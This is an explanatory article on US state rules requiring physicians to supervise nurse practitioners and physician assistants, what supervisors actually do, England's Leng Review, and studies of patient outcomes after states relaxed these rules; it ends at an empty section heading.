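# What supervision requirements achieve when supervisors cannot review most delegated work

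## What do supervision rules in medicine require?

A supervision requirement is a legal rule that lets one professional do certain work only under the responsibility of another, who usually has more training. Many licensed occupations have such rules, and researchers have studied them most closely in American medicine, where state law decides who may diagnose, prescribe and give anesthesia. For decades, most states let nurse practitioners, physician assistants and nurse anesthetists do these things only with some form of physician involvement. Many states have since loosened or dropped the requirement.

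Many of these rules make the physician answerable for all of another person's work while requiring the physician to review only a small part of it. For example, according to the Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners' *FAQ* for supervising physicians, dated October 2016, the physician must review at least 20% of the supervisee's charts. The physician must also make sure that the supervisee meets the standard of care at all times, including with patients whose charts the physician never opened. A physician who has reviewed the required 20% can therefore still face discipline for inadequate supervision if the problems are in the other charts. The central principle in *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), is that the physician keeps ultimate responsibility for the care wherever state law requires supervision.

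### The three professions

A nurse practitioner (NP) is a registered nurse with a graduate degree who examines patients, diagnoses and prescribes. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP) estimates that the United States has more than 400,000 NPs. A nurse anesthetist is a registered nurse with graduate training in giving anesthesia. Many state laws group both with nurse-midwives and clinical nurse specialists as "advanced practice registered nurses", or APRNs. Wisconsin law, for example, requires new APRNs to complete a graduate-level program and hold a national certification. A physician assistant (PA), called a physician associate in some places, instead completes a master's program of a little over two years, based on a shortened version of the medical curriculum.

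Physicians train for longer than nurse practitioners (NPs), physician assistants (PAs) or nurse anesthetists. Medical school takes four years, followed by at least three years of residency, in which new doctors treat patients full time under supervision. A typical NP program includes some hundreds of supervised clinical hours, a PA program around 2,000, and a residency many thousands. The gap is smaller than those figures suggest for people who worked for years as nurses before graduate school, and it narrows with experience on the job. It is also smaller in anesthesia, where the nurse has usually worked in intensive care and then spent about three years training in anesthesia.

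The federal Drug Enforcement Administration, which registers prescribers of controlled drugs, classifies NPs and PAs as "mid-level practitioners". Both professions' associations object that the label suggests care of middling quality and ranks people with different training on a single scale. The AAFP prefers "non-physician clinicians".

### The legal forms of supervision

States build supervision out of a handful of parts, and few use all of them.

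The most common requirement is a collaborative agreement, a written contract between practitioner and physician that the law makes a condition of practice. The Missouri State Board of Nursing's *Title 20—Department of Commerce and Insurance* gives a detailed example. Both parties must sign the agreement before it takes effect, review it at least once a year and keep it for eight years after it ends. It must identify the controlled drugs that the nurse may prescribe and set guidelines for when to consult the physician or refer a patient. The physician must also tell the state medical board the name of each nurse with whom they have an agreement. These requirements settle who is responsible and for what kind of work, but a physician could comply with them before the nurse had seen any patients.

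A co-signature is a supervisor's signature on a record or order that someone else wrote. AAPA's *Chart Cosignature*, a 2019 brief from the PAs' professional association, traces the practice to the profession's early years, when physicians signed PAs' entries to show that they were overseeing the work. AAPA says most states no longer require co-signatures, and the few that do typically require them on about 10% of charts. AAPA campaigns against such requirements, but its description is consistent with Washington State's law. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Signing and attesting to required documentation*, a physician need not countersign a PA's orders, even if a hospital's bylaws say otherwise. Washington still requires the PA to have a collaboration agreement with a physician.

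States that want physicians to look at actual cases usually set a chart-review quota, which is a share or number of patient records to review in each period. Tennessee's quota is 20%, but regardless of the quota, the physician must personally review every case in which the patient receives a controlled drug or asks for a physician's review, a prescription falls outside the agreed protocols, or review is "medically indicated". The physician has ten days from the examination to do the review and thirty to certify it in the chart. The "medically indicated" category is difficult to apply because the physician has not yet seen the chart and will normally depend on the supervisee to say that it needs a second look.

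Missouri requires less. The physician must review at least 10% of the services that the nurse delivers and at least 20% of the cases in which the nurse prescribed a controlled drug. The nurse must send the physician documentation at least every fourteen days. The controlled-drug reviews count toward the overall 10% and can be enough to meet it. If a nurse prescribes controlled drugs in half of all cases, reviewing 20% of those cases covers 10% of the total, so the physician can meet both requirements without reviewing any of the other cases.

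New York does not set a percentage of charts to review. Guidance from the New York State Education Department, which licenses the professions there, requires the collaborating physician to review records at least every three months. The physician and NP decide how many charts to review, considering the NP's experience, how well the physician knows the NP's abilities, the patients and the setting. These factors are sensible, but the guidance still allows the physician to review only a handful of charts a quarter. New York also differs on responsibility. Its law makes NPs independently responsible for their diagnoses and treatment, although the physician's view prevails if the two disagree about a patient and their agreement has no procedure for resolving the dispute.

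The more people a physician supervises, the more reading a quota requires. Missouri caps the number at six full-time-equivalent NPs or other advanced practice nurses per physician, according to AANP's *State Policy Fact Sheet* of October 2025. Reviewing 10% of the cases of six full-time nurses means reading the equivalent of 60% of one full-time nurse's cases, in addition to seeing any patients of the physician's own. Tennessee has no general cap. Its board lets physicians decide how many people to supervise, provided they can keep up with the reviews and site visits. A Tennessee physician with five full-time supervisees would have to read as many charts as one of them writes.

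Some states also regulate where the physician must be. Missouri once required the physician and nurse to be within 30 miles of each other, or 50 in areas short of health professionals, and widened the limit to 75 miles by road in 2018, according to the American Med Spa Association's *Missouri Relaxes Geographic Limitations on APRN's Collaborative Agreements* (2018). *No More Mileage Radius?* (2024), by the law firm Lashly & Baer, reports that the state's medical and nursing boards proposed abolishing the limit in February 2024. The rule in force since July 2024 has no mileage limit. Instead, the physician must be immediately available at all times, in person or by telecommunication. Where the nurse diagnoses and starts treatment, the physician must also be present at least once every two weeks, though video is allowed for some telehealth work. Tennessee requires the physician to visit each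 remote site every thirty days. That rule is more than 25 years old and exempts free clinics and community mental health centers, according to the Tennessee Medical Association's *BME Interprets APRN and PA Site Visit Requirement for Telehealth* (2022).

The main rule for nurse anesthetists is a federal condition for hospitals, the Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR 482.52*. It requires either the operating practitioner or an immediately available anesthesiologist to supervise the nurse. The operating practitioner is usually a surgeon, who is busy with the operation and has less training in anesthesia than the nurse, so the supervisor is not always the more expert of the two. A rule in the Federal Register (2001) lets a state's governor request an exemption from this requirement in writing, after consulting the state's boards of medicine and nursing.

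The last form of supervision is temporary. The state requires a set number of hours with a physician, after which the practitioner may work without supervision. *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* (Phillips, 2026) surveyed all fifty states and Washington, D.C., and the required hours vary widely. Colorado requires 750 hours, which is under five months of full-time work, Minnesota 2,080, or one year, and New York 3,600. Arkansas requires 6,240 hours, or three years, and Oklahoma requires the same number before an NP may prescribe independently. This eightfold range can't come from a shared view of how long a new NP needs supervision, and bargaining in each legislature probably explains much of it. New York's version is also provisional, since the legislature has extended it only to July 2030 (Dermatology Times, *New York Extends Nurse Practitioner Independent Practice Authority Through 2030*,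 2026).

### How many states still require it

AANP's *State Practice Environment* map sorts the states into three groups. In full practice states, NPs may evaluate patients, diagnose, order and interpret tests, and prescribe, all under the authority of the state nursing board. Reduced practice states either require a career-long collaborative agreement with another health provider or limit the settings in which NPs may do part of their work. Restricted practice states require career-long supervision, delegation or team management. New York counts as a full practice state even though its new NPs need a physician for their first 3,600 hours, because that requirement is not career-long.

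Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) lists AANP's classification of each state. In July 2026, the full group had 27 states and Washington, D.C., the reduced group had 12 states, including Wisconsin, and the restricted group had 11. On September 1, 2026, a new Wisconsin law opened a route to practice without a collaborating physician. By AANP's test, this moves Wisconsin into the full group, making the count 28 states plus Washington, D.C., 11 reduced and 11 restricted. The Wisconsin Nurses Association calls Wisconsin the 29th state with full practice authority, which matches this count if the association includes Washington, D.C.

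Other counts differ by more than that. McMichael and Markowitz (2020), in *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws*, read the statutes and regulations themselves and, in a 2023 revision, found 32 states with full practice authority, more than AANP counts three years later. Their list includes Florida, Illinois and Arkansas, which AANP leaves out of its full group. Either classification of Florida can be defended, because its law frees NPs from physician oversight only in primary care and the lists may differ on whether a partial release counts. California may cause the next disagreement. AANP lists it as restricted, but the first NPs there become eligible for fully independent practice in 2026 under a law described in *Expanding APRN Authority*, by the firm Quarles. A study that compares "full practice" states with the rest therefore depends on which list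 it uses.

McMichael and Markowitz also argue that the difference between "supervision" and "collaboration" matters little, because under either term an NP cannot treat patients without a physician's involvement. Missouri's example supports their argument, since its rule uses "collaboration" throughout and AANP still classifies the state as restricted practice.

A change in state law does not always remove the physician either. *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that before practicing independently, a Wisconsin nurse must complete 3,840 hours of clinical work as a registered nurse and another 3,840 in an advanced role with a physician or dentist immediately available. The nurse must spend at least two years at each stage and then apply to the nursing board. Employers may still require collaborative agreements. Medicare, the federal insurance program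 for older people, covers nurse practitioners' services only when they work in collaboration with a physician, and it is unclear how the agency will treat Wisconsin nurses who practice independently under the new law.

PAs remain more closely tied to physicians. The AAFP reports that nearly all states require some supervision or collaboration for them. These requirements are changing quickly, though, and AAPA (2026) counted more than thirty state legislative wins for the profession by late August.

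### What supervision might do

A supervision requirement could protect patients in at least four ways, and the legal forms serve them unequally.

Chart review can catch an error only if the physician sees the case, notices the mistake and still has time to act. A chart that arrives after fourteen days comes too late to help a child whose meningitis was missed. It may still come early enough for the physician to correct the dose of a blood-pressure drug that the patient will take for years, or to notice that a practitioner keeps making the same mistake.

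Supervision could also help practitioners with hard cases. The rule that the physician must be reachable serves this purpose without any chart review, but it works only if the practitioner recognizes a hard case and is willing to call.

A third possibility is that practitioners take more care when a physician may read their charts. This could hold even if the physician rarely finds a problem, as long as the practitioner cannot predict which charts the physician will read. Neither the Tennessee guidance nor the Missouri rule requires the physician to pick charts at random, and letting the practitioner choose them would remove most of this effect.

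Finally, the requirement helps decide who is responsible for harm. The law can name a responsible physician even if that physician has never opened a chart, although what this costs the physician in fees, insurance and lawsuits is more complicated.

These functions are separable, so a state can drop one and keep another. Washington no longer requires a physician to countersign a PA's orders, but it still requires that the PA have a physician to consult. A finding that chart review catches few errors would not show whether consulting a physician by phone helps.

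How well supervision catches errors depends heavily on what the physician does with the chart. Nominal sign-off is approval without an examination that could reveal an error. In substantive review, the reviewer forms a separate judgment and can change the result. Both can end in the same signature. AAPA advises in its brief that, where a rule calls for co-signatures, electronic records should let physicians sign "quickly and conveniently". This is reasonable advice for a busy clinic, but it also makes the signature weaker evidence that anyone read the note.

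Even a careful chart review can miss errors, because the practitioner under review wrote the chart. A physician can spot a prescription that clashes with a recorded allergy, but won't find a lump in the notes if the practitioner never felt it.

Some rules require more than reading. Missouri's covers patients whose problems are neither minor and short-lived nor well defined. When such a patient has a new or significantly changed condition, the physician must examine the patient and approve or write the treatment plan within two weeks. Medicare goes further in anesthesia. It pays a physician for "medical direction" of up to four anesthesia cases at once, under a federal rule reprinted in PocketLaw's *Conditions for payment*. The physician must examine each patient beforehand, prescribe the anesthesia plan and take part personally in the most demanding stages, including putting the patient under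 and bringing the patient round where those apply. This is a condition of payment, and a hospital may lawfully use a looser arrangement and bill for it differently. But the rule shows what substantive review of every case involves, and why it lets a physician direct no more than four cases at once.

The rule's documentation clause, in FindLaw's *Conditions for payment*, also requires the physician to record having done these things. Missouri's medical board can ask a physician for evidence of chart review. In both cases the regulator sees a record that the physician made. It can count the signatures but can't tell from them whether the physician read the charts. McMichael and Markowitz note that there is no systematic evidence that providers comply with such requirements.

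## What do supervising physicians do in practice?

In a 2026 survey of 1,486 NPs in North Carolina, 45.2% said their supervising physician never reviewed their care plans or clinical notes. North Carolina has one of the stricter laws, and according to AANP, NPs there need an agreement with a physician for as long as they practice. Jennifer Perry and Chandra Speight, both NPs, ran the survey and presented it at AANP's annual meeting. JUCM's *NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians*, a news item in an urgent care journal, gives the main results.

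### What nurse practitioners report

Of the North Carolina NPs, 34.8% had not shared a practice site with their supervisor in the previous six months, and another 9.8% rarely saw the supervisor. Almost two-thirds never conducted a visit together with the physician (64.9%). Over 71% did not share a group of patients with the physician, so the physician would often know a patient only through the NP's notes, if at all.

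Access to the physician was more common than chart review. While 30.8% of NPs could rarely or never discuss a patient's care with the physician during the visit, the rest presumably could at least some of the time. Even so, 59.8% disagreed that having a supervising physician helped them practice effectively. That is more than the share whose notes went unreviewed, so some of the NPs who disagreed must have had their notes reviewed. Some of the other 40% may have been neutral.

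It is unclear how Perry and Speight recruited the NPs or how many declined to answer. NPs who resent an absent supervisor have more reason to fill in such a survey than those who are content, and AANP, which hosted the presentation, campaigns against these agreements. The survey therefore can't establish that nearly half of North Carolina's NPs go without review. But even if the sample is biased, 45.2% of 1,486 is about 670 people. Unless they misreported, at least that many NPs in a state that requires supervision had a supervisor who, as far as they knew, never looked at their notes.

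The phrase "as far as they knew" matters because NPs know whether the physician was in the building and whether anyone answered when they called, but they may not know that the physician read a chart and had no comments. The 45.2% probably better reflects how many NPs never got feedback on their notes, although a review that the NP never hears about can hardly correct a bad habit. The NPs' answers are the weakest evidence on whether supervision prevents harm, because an NP who misses a diagnosis without realizing it has no reason to think that closer supervision would have helped.

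Surveys by physicians' organizations have found much more favorable views. The American Medical Association's *Survey Insights* (2025) reports a national survey of 502 NPs, in which 88% of those on "physician-led" teams were satisfied with the arrangement and 98% called discussing complex cases with physicians a benefit. A companion survey of 500 PAs found 94% satisfied. The association opposes independent practice, and its definition of a physician-led team is broad enough to include NPs whose only link to a physician is a written agreement.

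These results are largely compatible with North Carolina's, because the association asked NPs about working with physicians, while Perry and Speight asked about having a supervising physician. An NP may learn a lot from a physician they work with but nothing from the one named in the agreement. In the national survey, 95% of NPs were on physician-led teams, at a time when roughly half the states required no career-long agreement. Many NPs evidently work with physicians because they or their employers choose to.

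Ritter (2018), in *Exploring Collaborative Practice Agreements Between Nurse Practitioners And Physicians*, surveyed Florida NPs recruited at a state conference and through public licensing data. Of those who answered, 24% said their agreement contained no terms of physician collaboration. These agreements met the legal requirement without committing the physician to do anything. They were more common among self-employed NPs, those working outside hospitals and those who paid the physician for the agreement. An NP who works alone in a clinic has fewer colleagues to ask than one in a hospital, so agreements without these terms tended to occur where a committed physician might have been most useful. Ritter, Bowles and colleagues (2020) later published the research as a journal article, *Nurse Practitioner State-Required Collaborative Practice Agreements*.

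A physician and an NP who have worked together for years may talk every day without putting the arrangement in writing, so an agreement without terms does not prove that the physician is absent. But if the physician stops answering the phone, the NP has no written terms to cite.

### What physicians report

Physicians also describe fairly light supervision. Morning Consult's *Physicians' Attitudes & Perceptions on Physician Associates* (2025) covers 999 fully qualified physicians, 526 of whom worked with PAs. Of these, 8% spent no time actively monitoring PAs and 75% spent between 1% and 25% of their working time on it. Just 18% said that PAs developed treatment plans only after consulting them. When Morning Consult asked how often physicians were in the room while a PA saw a patient, 49% answered never and 10% daily. The published chart doesn't make clear whether Morning Consult asked this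 only of physicians who work with PAs, and including the others would inflate the "never" answers.

Only 31% of the physicians who worked with PAs said they had a thorough knowledge of PAs' education and certification. This is a problem for any system in which the physician decides what to delegate and how much to check.

AAPA, the PAs' association, commissioned the survey and uses it to argue that the law should change to match practice (AAPA, 2025). Someone who thinks PAs need supervision could draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The numbers are fairly credible, because a physician who answers for a PA's work has a reason to exaggerate the attention it gets. But the main category, 1% to 25% of working time, is too wide to be very informative. In a forty-hour week it covers anything from 24 minutes to ten hours, and ten hours a week with one PA would be serious supervision.

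Emergency departments probably have closer supervision than most clinics, because the physician and the practitioner often work the same shift. *Emergency Physician Assessment of Productivity and Supervision Practices* (Schreyer, Kuhn and Norton, 2025) surveyed members of an emergency physicians' association in late 2023. The physicians treated an average of 2.6 patients an hour. They reported that 59% of visits were under direct supervision, where the physician sees and evaluates every one of the supervisee's patients. Under indirect supervision, the physician discusses each patient with the supervisee during the visit but may not see the patient. In the loosest arrangement, the physician only reads the chart afterwards.

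The 59% covers supervision of resident doctors as well as NPs and PAs. Physicians supervised residents mostly directly but supervised NPs and PAs both directly and indirectly, so the share for NPs and PAs alone is probably lower.

Schreyer and colleagues report how many people the physicians thought they could safely supervise, but not how many they did supervise. For direct supervision, the most common answer was one for NPs and PAs and two or three for residents. Sixty of the 196 physicians said that no number was safe under indirect supervision. State law can be far more permissive. In 2021, Florida raised the number of PAs that one physician may supervise from four to ten, and it sets no limit for NPs.

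Limited time explains why the physicians' answers were so low. If a physician's own load is 2.6 patients an hour, each patient gets about 23 minutes. If the physician also has to see all the patients of one PA who works at the same speed, the time falls to under 12 minutes each. With ten such PAs on the same shift, it falls to about two minutes, which leaves no time for writing notes. A physician therefore can't directly supervise all ten PAs, even if they intend to.

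Despite these doubts about ratios, 84% of the physicians considered the supervision at their own workplace safe. The exception was community hospitals where physicians worked for a contract-management group (a company that supplies emergency staff), where only 63% did. These physicians also reported less direct supervision, though the paper gives the share as 45% in one place and 27% in another. Schreyer and colleagues point out that emergency physicians may have little control over how many people they supervise. If so, a rule that holds physicians responsible puts pressure on people who can't change the staffing.

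These findings come from a survey with a 4.8% response rate, in which physicians judged their own practice. They are useful mainly as evidence of what some supervisors consider feasible.

The number of encounters physicians supervise varies a lot, even within one specialty. In Today's Hospitalist, *How often are hospitalists supervising NP/PA patient encounters?* reports that adult hospitalists, who treat adults admitted to hospital, supervise an average of 6.2 NP or PA encounters per shift. Half of them never supervise any. If the average includes that half, the others supervise about twelve per shift.

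### What record systems could show

Surveys depend on physicians' memory and candor, but electronic health records could provide evidence that doesn't. Nearly every system keeps an audit log of who opened a note and when, as *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains, and such logs can serve as evidence in malpractice cases. Researchers could use them to measure how long after a visit the physician signed the note, whether the physician looked at the test results before signing, and how long the note stayed open. A log can't prove that a physician thought about a note, but if a four-page note was open for only three seconds, the physician almost certainly didn't review it.

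Very little research of this kind seems to exist for physicians who supervise NPs or PAs. Studies of record logs usually measure how much time clinicians spend on paperwork, without separating co-signing from other tasks. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* discusses one such study and notes that the study includes visits in which the physician may only have had to attest a note by a resident or practitioner. Those visits lower the average time spent on documentation. The data therefore contain the relevant signatures, but the averages do not show them separately.

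*Comparison of Work Patterns Between Physicians and Advanced Practice Practitioners* has a similar limitation for this purpose. Physicians in medical specialties spent 20.3 fewer minutes a day on notes than advanced practice practitioners in their field, and surgeons spent 22 fewer. In primary care the gap was only 4.3 minutes. Physicians might spend less time because practitioners write notes that physicians then sign, or because the two groups see different patients, but we can't tell which from daily totals.

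*Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* reports that earlier studies in hospitals found that physicians favor the "assessment and plan" section of a note, where the writer states the diagnosis and what to do about it. Focusing on this section is a sensible way to catch up on a patient, but it would be a weak check for a supervisor, because a wrong diagnosis often looks reasonable until the reader compares it with the symptoms and test results.

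The closest evidence on sign-off comes from a different kind of oversight. *Pharmacist-Physician Communications in a Highly Computerised Hospital* examined 34,506 messages that pharmacists attached to prescriptions in 2012, asking for a review. Staff signed off 46.6% of the messages, about two-thirds of those within 48 hours. Pharmacists made 39% of the sign-offs. Junior doctors made about the same number, so they signed off only 18% of all messages. Among the 9,991 messages with a traceable outcome, 36% led to the change the pharmacist had requested.

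The study shows that sign-off and action are separate measures, even in a hospital where the computer records both. Someone may have read a message without signing it off, and a doctor may have had good reason to leave a prescription unchanged. NPs' notes also differ from pharmacists' queries, and a legal duty to co-sign may produce a higher completion rate.

### The Leng Review in England

England recently examined the same problem nationally. The National Health Service (NHS) employs more than 3,500 physician associates, who correspond to American PAs, and about 120 anesthesia associates, who help give anesthesia. Both work under doctors. Several patients died after receiving care from physician associates, and doctors objected to plans to hire many more. The government then asked Gillian Leng, a physician, to review the two roles.

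*The Leng review* (Leng, 2025) found that the NHS had often expanded the workforce without preparing the supervisors. Some employers used physician associates to fill gaps in doctors' rotas without ensuring that supervisors understood the role or had the time and skills to oversee it. Many doctors worried about the time supervision took, the lack of training for it, and uncertainty about how it was supposed to work.

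Doctors also told Leng that supervisors regularly caught and prevented potential safety incidents. If that is right, supervision in England catches errors, and some physician associates look safe in the statistics partly because a doctor intervened. But the review gives no count of these incidents, and many of the doctors were involved in a bitter dispute over the role. Leng judged the safety research limited and generally of low quality, and noted that studies did little to account for differences in supervision.

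The Leng review also surveyed staff, and the results show the risk of relying on one group's account. In its *Survey of healthcare professionals* (2025), 91% of physician associates said that patients at their service were always told when they were seeing a physician associate, compared with 6% of resident doctors, who are still in specialist training. Similarly, 84% of physician associates agreed that their employer had clearly defined the physician associate role, compared with 5% of resident doctors. The two groups did not all work in the same places, but differences between workplaces are unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

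Anyone could fill in the survey, and stakeholders had warned of organized campaigns to influence it. It drew 131 responses from people who said they were anesthesia associates, more than the 120 employed by the NHS, though former staff and trainees could explain the difference. The written comments are more informative about supervision. Hospital doctors described extra work from supervising, double-checking and doing tasks physician associates were not qualified to do. In general practice, some respondents reported the same burden, but others said physician associates had taken over routine cases and freed doctors for harder ones.

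Several of Leng's 18 recommendations address supervision directly. Each physician associate should have a named doctor as line manager and work in a team led by a senior clinician. Supervising doctors should receive training and extra time for the job, whereas most of the American rules set duties for the physician without setting aside time to perform them. Physician associates should not see "undifferentiated" patients, meaning those whom no clinician has yet assessed, except under national protocols. Leng also proposed renaming the role "physician assistant".

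The government accepted all 18 recommendations on July 16, 2025, the day the review came out, according to the health secretary's statement to Parliament (Streeting, 2025). NHS England then wrote to hospitals and primary care networks in its *Response to the recommendations of the Independent Review of Physician Associates* (2025). Restrictions on physician associates' work seem to have followed quickly. Wilkinson (2026), in *PAs working under reduced scopes of practice, survey suggests*, reports that 76% of almost 500 physician associates who answered an online questionnaire said their scope of practice had shrunk since the review.

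It is less clear whether supervisors have received the time and training. DAUK, a doctors' association, has published a checklist for NHS organizations that includes whether supervising doctors have training and protected time, which suggests that DAUK does not assume they have either. It also covers how employers will check that physician associates have registered with the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, from December 13, 2026.

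The protocol for undifferentiated patients is still a draft. Pye (2026), in *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*, reports that Leng's version would let physician associates see these patients if they work in a team led by a consultant (a senior specialist) and a doctor makes the final diagnosis. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, says that physician associates must not assess such patients. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) has asked its members for comments. In September, a judge was considering whether a legal challenge to how the NHS is carrying out the review should proceed to a full hearing, according to Fitness to Practise News' *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (2026).

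The draft would require more of doctors than an American chart-review quota does, because a doctor would have to make a decision about every undifferentiated patient. This protects patients less if the doctor doesn't examine them, because a doctor who makes the final diagnosis from the physician associate's account will miss whatever the associate missed.

### From daily contact to a name on a form

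Clinicians don't agree on what supervision means. *Views and experiences of nurse practitioners and medical practitioners with collaborative practice* reviewed existing research and found that some physicians understood supervision as consulting with the NP about patients, and others as simply being available on site. Some NPs experienced supervision as control, while others valued having someone nearby.

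The supervision NPs receive varies as much as people's definitions of it. Rudner and Kung (2017), in *An Assessment of Physician Supervision of Nurse Practitioners*, asked Florida NPs how much of the time a physician was on site, what share of their records the physician reviewed and how many patients they had to consult the physician about. More experienced NPs generally had less supervision on all three measures, as one would hope if physicians were adjusting supervision to need. But under the same state law, some NPs with no experience had no physician oversight, and some with more than twenty years' experience had extensive oversight.

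One likely reason for limited supervision is that doctors have other work to do. In a survey of clinical associates, a similar profession in South Africa, *Clinical associates and access to healthcare in the Eastern Cape province* found that 55% worked with no direct supervision from a doctor and 7.5% always had it. Of those without constant supervision, 95% said the doctors were busy with other things. The survey was probably small, since its percentages fit a sample of about 40, but the explanation is plausible almost anywhere that hires such practitioners to make up for a shortage of doctors.

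A supervision requirement can therefore mean a physician who sees every patient, one who answers the phone, or one who signed an agreement years ago and has not been in touch since. For an NP with the last kind of physician, repealing the law would change little besides the paperwork. Repeal could matter a great deal to a new NP whose physician reads the charts and calls about them, unless the employer kept the arrangement.

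## Do patients fare worse when a state drops the requirement?

Most studies of states that stopped requiring physicians to supervise NPs find that patients did about as well afterwards, and several find that they did better. The main exception found more deaths from prescription opioids, though probably more because physicians prescribed more freely than because NPs did. All of these studies estimate the whole effect of changing the law, which both removes a check on care and makes care easier to get.

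### How researchers compare states

States that keep the requirement differ from other states in many ways that affect health. In the survey data used in *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025), 79% of people in states that kept the requirement through 2019 had health insurance in 2010, compared with 83% in states that dropped it during the decade. A simple comparison of death rates would confuse the effect of supervision with the effect of insurance.

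Researchers therefore mostly use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that changed a law with the change in places that did not. Suppose State A drops the requirement in 2015. Its rate of preventable hospitalizations, meaning hospital stays that good outpatient care can usually prevent, falls from 100 per 10,000 people in 2014 to 88 in 2017. State B keeps the requirement, and its rate falls from 120 to 113 over the same period. The estimated effect of dropping the requirement is the difference between State A's drop of 12 and State B's drop of 7, or 5 fewer hospitalizations per 10,000 people. A researcher who looked only at State A would attribute all 12 to the change in law, including the improvement that was happening anyway. A researcher who compared only the 2017 rates would attribute the whole gap of 25 to the change in law, although the gap was already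 20 in 2014.

The method assumes that without the new law, State A's rate would have fallen by the same 7 as State B's. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two states' rates moved in parallel in the years before the change.

### What can go wrong

If a state loosens its rules because its health care is getting worse, the new law will look harmful. Ahn argues that the year a law passes is close to accidental, because these laws often pass only after a decade of political fighting. Ahn also found that no measured economic or health characteristic predicted when a reforming state would act. Some did predict whether a state would reform at all, so comparisons with states that never reformed are less reliable. For example, Texas, Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi kept their restrictions on NPs and also declined to expand Medicaid, the public insurance program for people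 with low incomes, although most states expanded it from 2014 onward. Researchers who ignored the expansion could attribute the benefits of insurance to NPs.

Researchers also disagree about which states changed their laws and when. McMichael and Markowitz reviewed 22 studies and found that some classified states by whether NPs could practice independently, some by whether they could prescribe, and most by whether they could do both. Many researchers took the dates of these changes from an annual survey of nursing legislation, whose older editions don't reliably show when a law took effect. If a study dates a law a year too early, it counts a year of supervised practice as unsupervised, which usually makes any effect, good or bad, look smaller.

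Researchers who start from the same legal database can still classify a state differently. Ahn counts Nevada as a reforming state from 2013. In *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, Currie, Li and Schnell (2023) leave it out because less experienced NPs there still need a physician-approved protocol to prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs.

States also change their laws in different years, which can bias older versions of difference-in-differences. Suppose State A's reform prevents 3 more hospitalizations per 10,000 each year as NPs gradually open clinics, and State C passes the same reform in 2018 with the same results. Between 2017 and 2019, the rate falls by 6 in both states. The older methods partly use State A as a comparison for State C, and that comparison shows no effect, although both reforms worked. If State A's benefit were growing faster than State C's,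 State C's reform would look harmful.

Economists worked out corrections for this problem mostly after 2018. Ahn, for instance, compares each reforming state only with states in the same region that had not reformed and would not for several years. Studies that predate these corrections may be right, but they deserve more caution, particularly where the effect probably grew over time.

### Prices, access and mental health

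According to *Scope-of-Practice Laws*, a summary from the free-market Mercatus Center, Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that restricting NPs' right to prescribe raised the price of a well-child exam by about $16, or 16%, but had no discernible effect on infant mortality or malpractice insurance premiums. Infant mortality is a weak test of supervision, however, because most infant deaths result from premature birth, birth defects and other problems that a supervisor reviewing a clinic's charts would have little chance of preventing.

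Traczynski and Udalova (2018) used a national household survey, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, to study states that let NPs practice and prescribe independently. According to Ahn's summary, people made more office visits, had more routine checkups and went to the emergency department less. They also reported better care, but a household survey measures quality mainly through what patients say, and patients can judge whether they got an appointment much better than whether the diagnosis was right.

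*Just what the nurse practitioner ordered* (Alexander and Schnell, 2019) tracked mental health from 1990 to 2014 using a large telephone survey and death records. After states let NPs prescribe without a physician, residents reported 0.17 fewer days of poor mental health a month (about two days a year), or 5% of the average. In states short of psychiatrists, the improvement was 0.29 days a month, or 9%.

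Deaths related to mental health, including suicides and accidental poisonings, also seemed to fall, but the overall estimate was imprecise. The decline was clearer in underserved counties, where these deaths fell by 11%. Alexander and Schnell also found some evidence that prescriptions for antidepressants and antipsychotics rose among disadvantaged patients, which supports the explanation that deaths fell because more people got treatment. Many of these patients had no psychiatrist, so they could benefit from an unsupervised NP's prescription even if a psychiatrist might have chosen a better drug.

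Results for children are similar. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health*, published in the *Southern Economic Journal*, used three waves of a national survey and found that parents rated their children's health more highly after states gave NPs independence. Parents' ratings are a well-established measure, but they may have risen partly because easier access to appointments made parents more confident about their children's health.

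### Did 12 fewer people per 100,000 die?

*Supply-Side Health Policy* (McMichael, 2023) covers "healthcare amenable deaths", which timely and effective care should prevent, across the United States from 2005 to 2019. McMichael found that relaxing NP laws reduced these deaths by 12 per 100,000 people and relaxing PA laws reduced them by 10, with larger reductions in rural areas.

These are very large effects. In a country of 330 million people, 12 per 100,000 is about 40,000 deaths a year, roughly as many as die on American roads. Under common definitions, there were very roughly 100 amenable deaths per 100,000 people a year in this period, so the reform would have prevented more than a tenth of them. That is a lot to expect from letting NPs practice without a physician's signature, since NPs in restricted states were already seeing patients.

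The estimate for PAs is even harder to believe. There are about half as many PAs as NPs, and most work in specialties alongside physicians. Nearly every state still tied PAs to a physician during these years, so the relaxed laws must mostly have loosened supervision without ending it. It would be surprising if looser supervision of PAs saved almost as many lives as independence for NPs. One explanation is that states that relaxed either law were also improving in ways the analysis did not fully capture.

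Access to care can save lives, and if access explains the result, the effect should be larger in rural areas, as it is. NPs who don't need a supervising physician can open clinics in towns without a physician, and physicians gain time if patients move to NPs. McMichael's result is therefore decent evidence against a large increase in deaths, but its estimate of lives saved is probably too high.

### Malpractice and discipline

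If unsupervised NPs harmed more patients, some of that harm should appear in lawsuits and disciplinary records. Markowitz and Smith (2024), in *Nurse practitioner scope of practice and patient harm*, looked at malpractice payouts and adverse action reports, which record discipline against a clinician. They used a version of difference-in-differences that compares proportional changes, so a rise from 10 cases to 20 counts the same as one from 50 to 100. Twenty states adopted full practice authority between 1998 and 2019, and Markowitz and Smith found no evidence of harm on either measure.

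The finding on payouts is a little more reassuring than it first appears. Dropping the requirement makes the NP more clearly the person to sue, so payouts against NPs might rise even if care stayed equally good. Payouts against physicians fell, but that is better evidence about who is liable than about how safe patients are.

But most patients harmed by a medical error never sue, and many don't know that an error occurred. Payouts against NPs are also rare, so a moderate rise in missed diagnoses could easily go undetected in payout data.

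### Hospital stays

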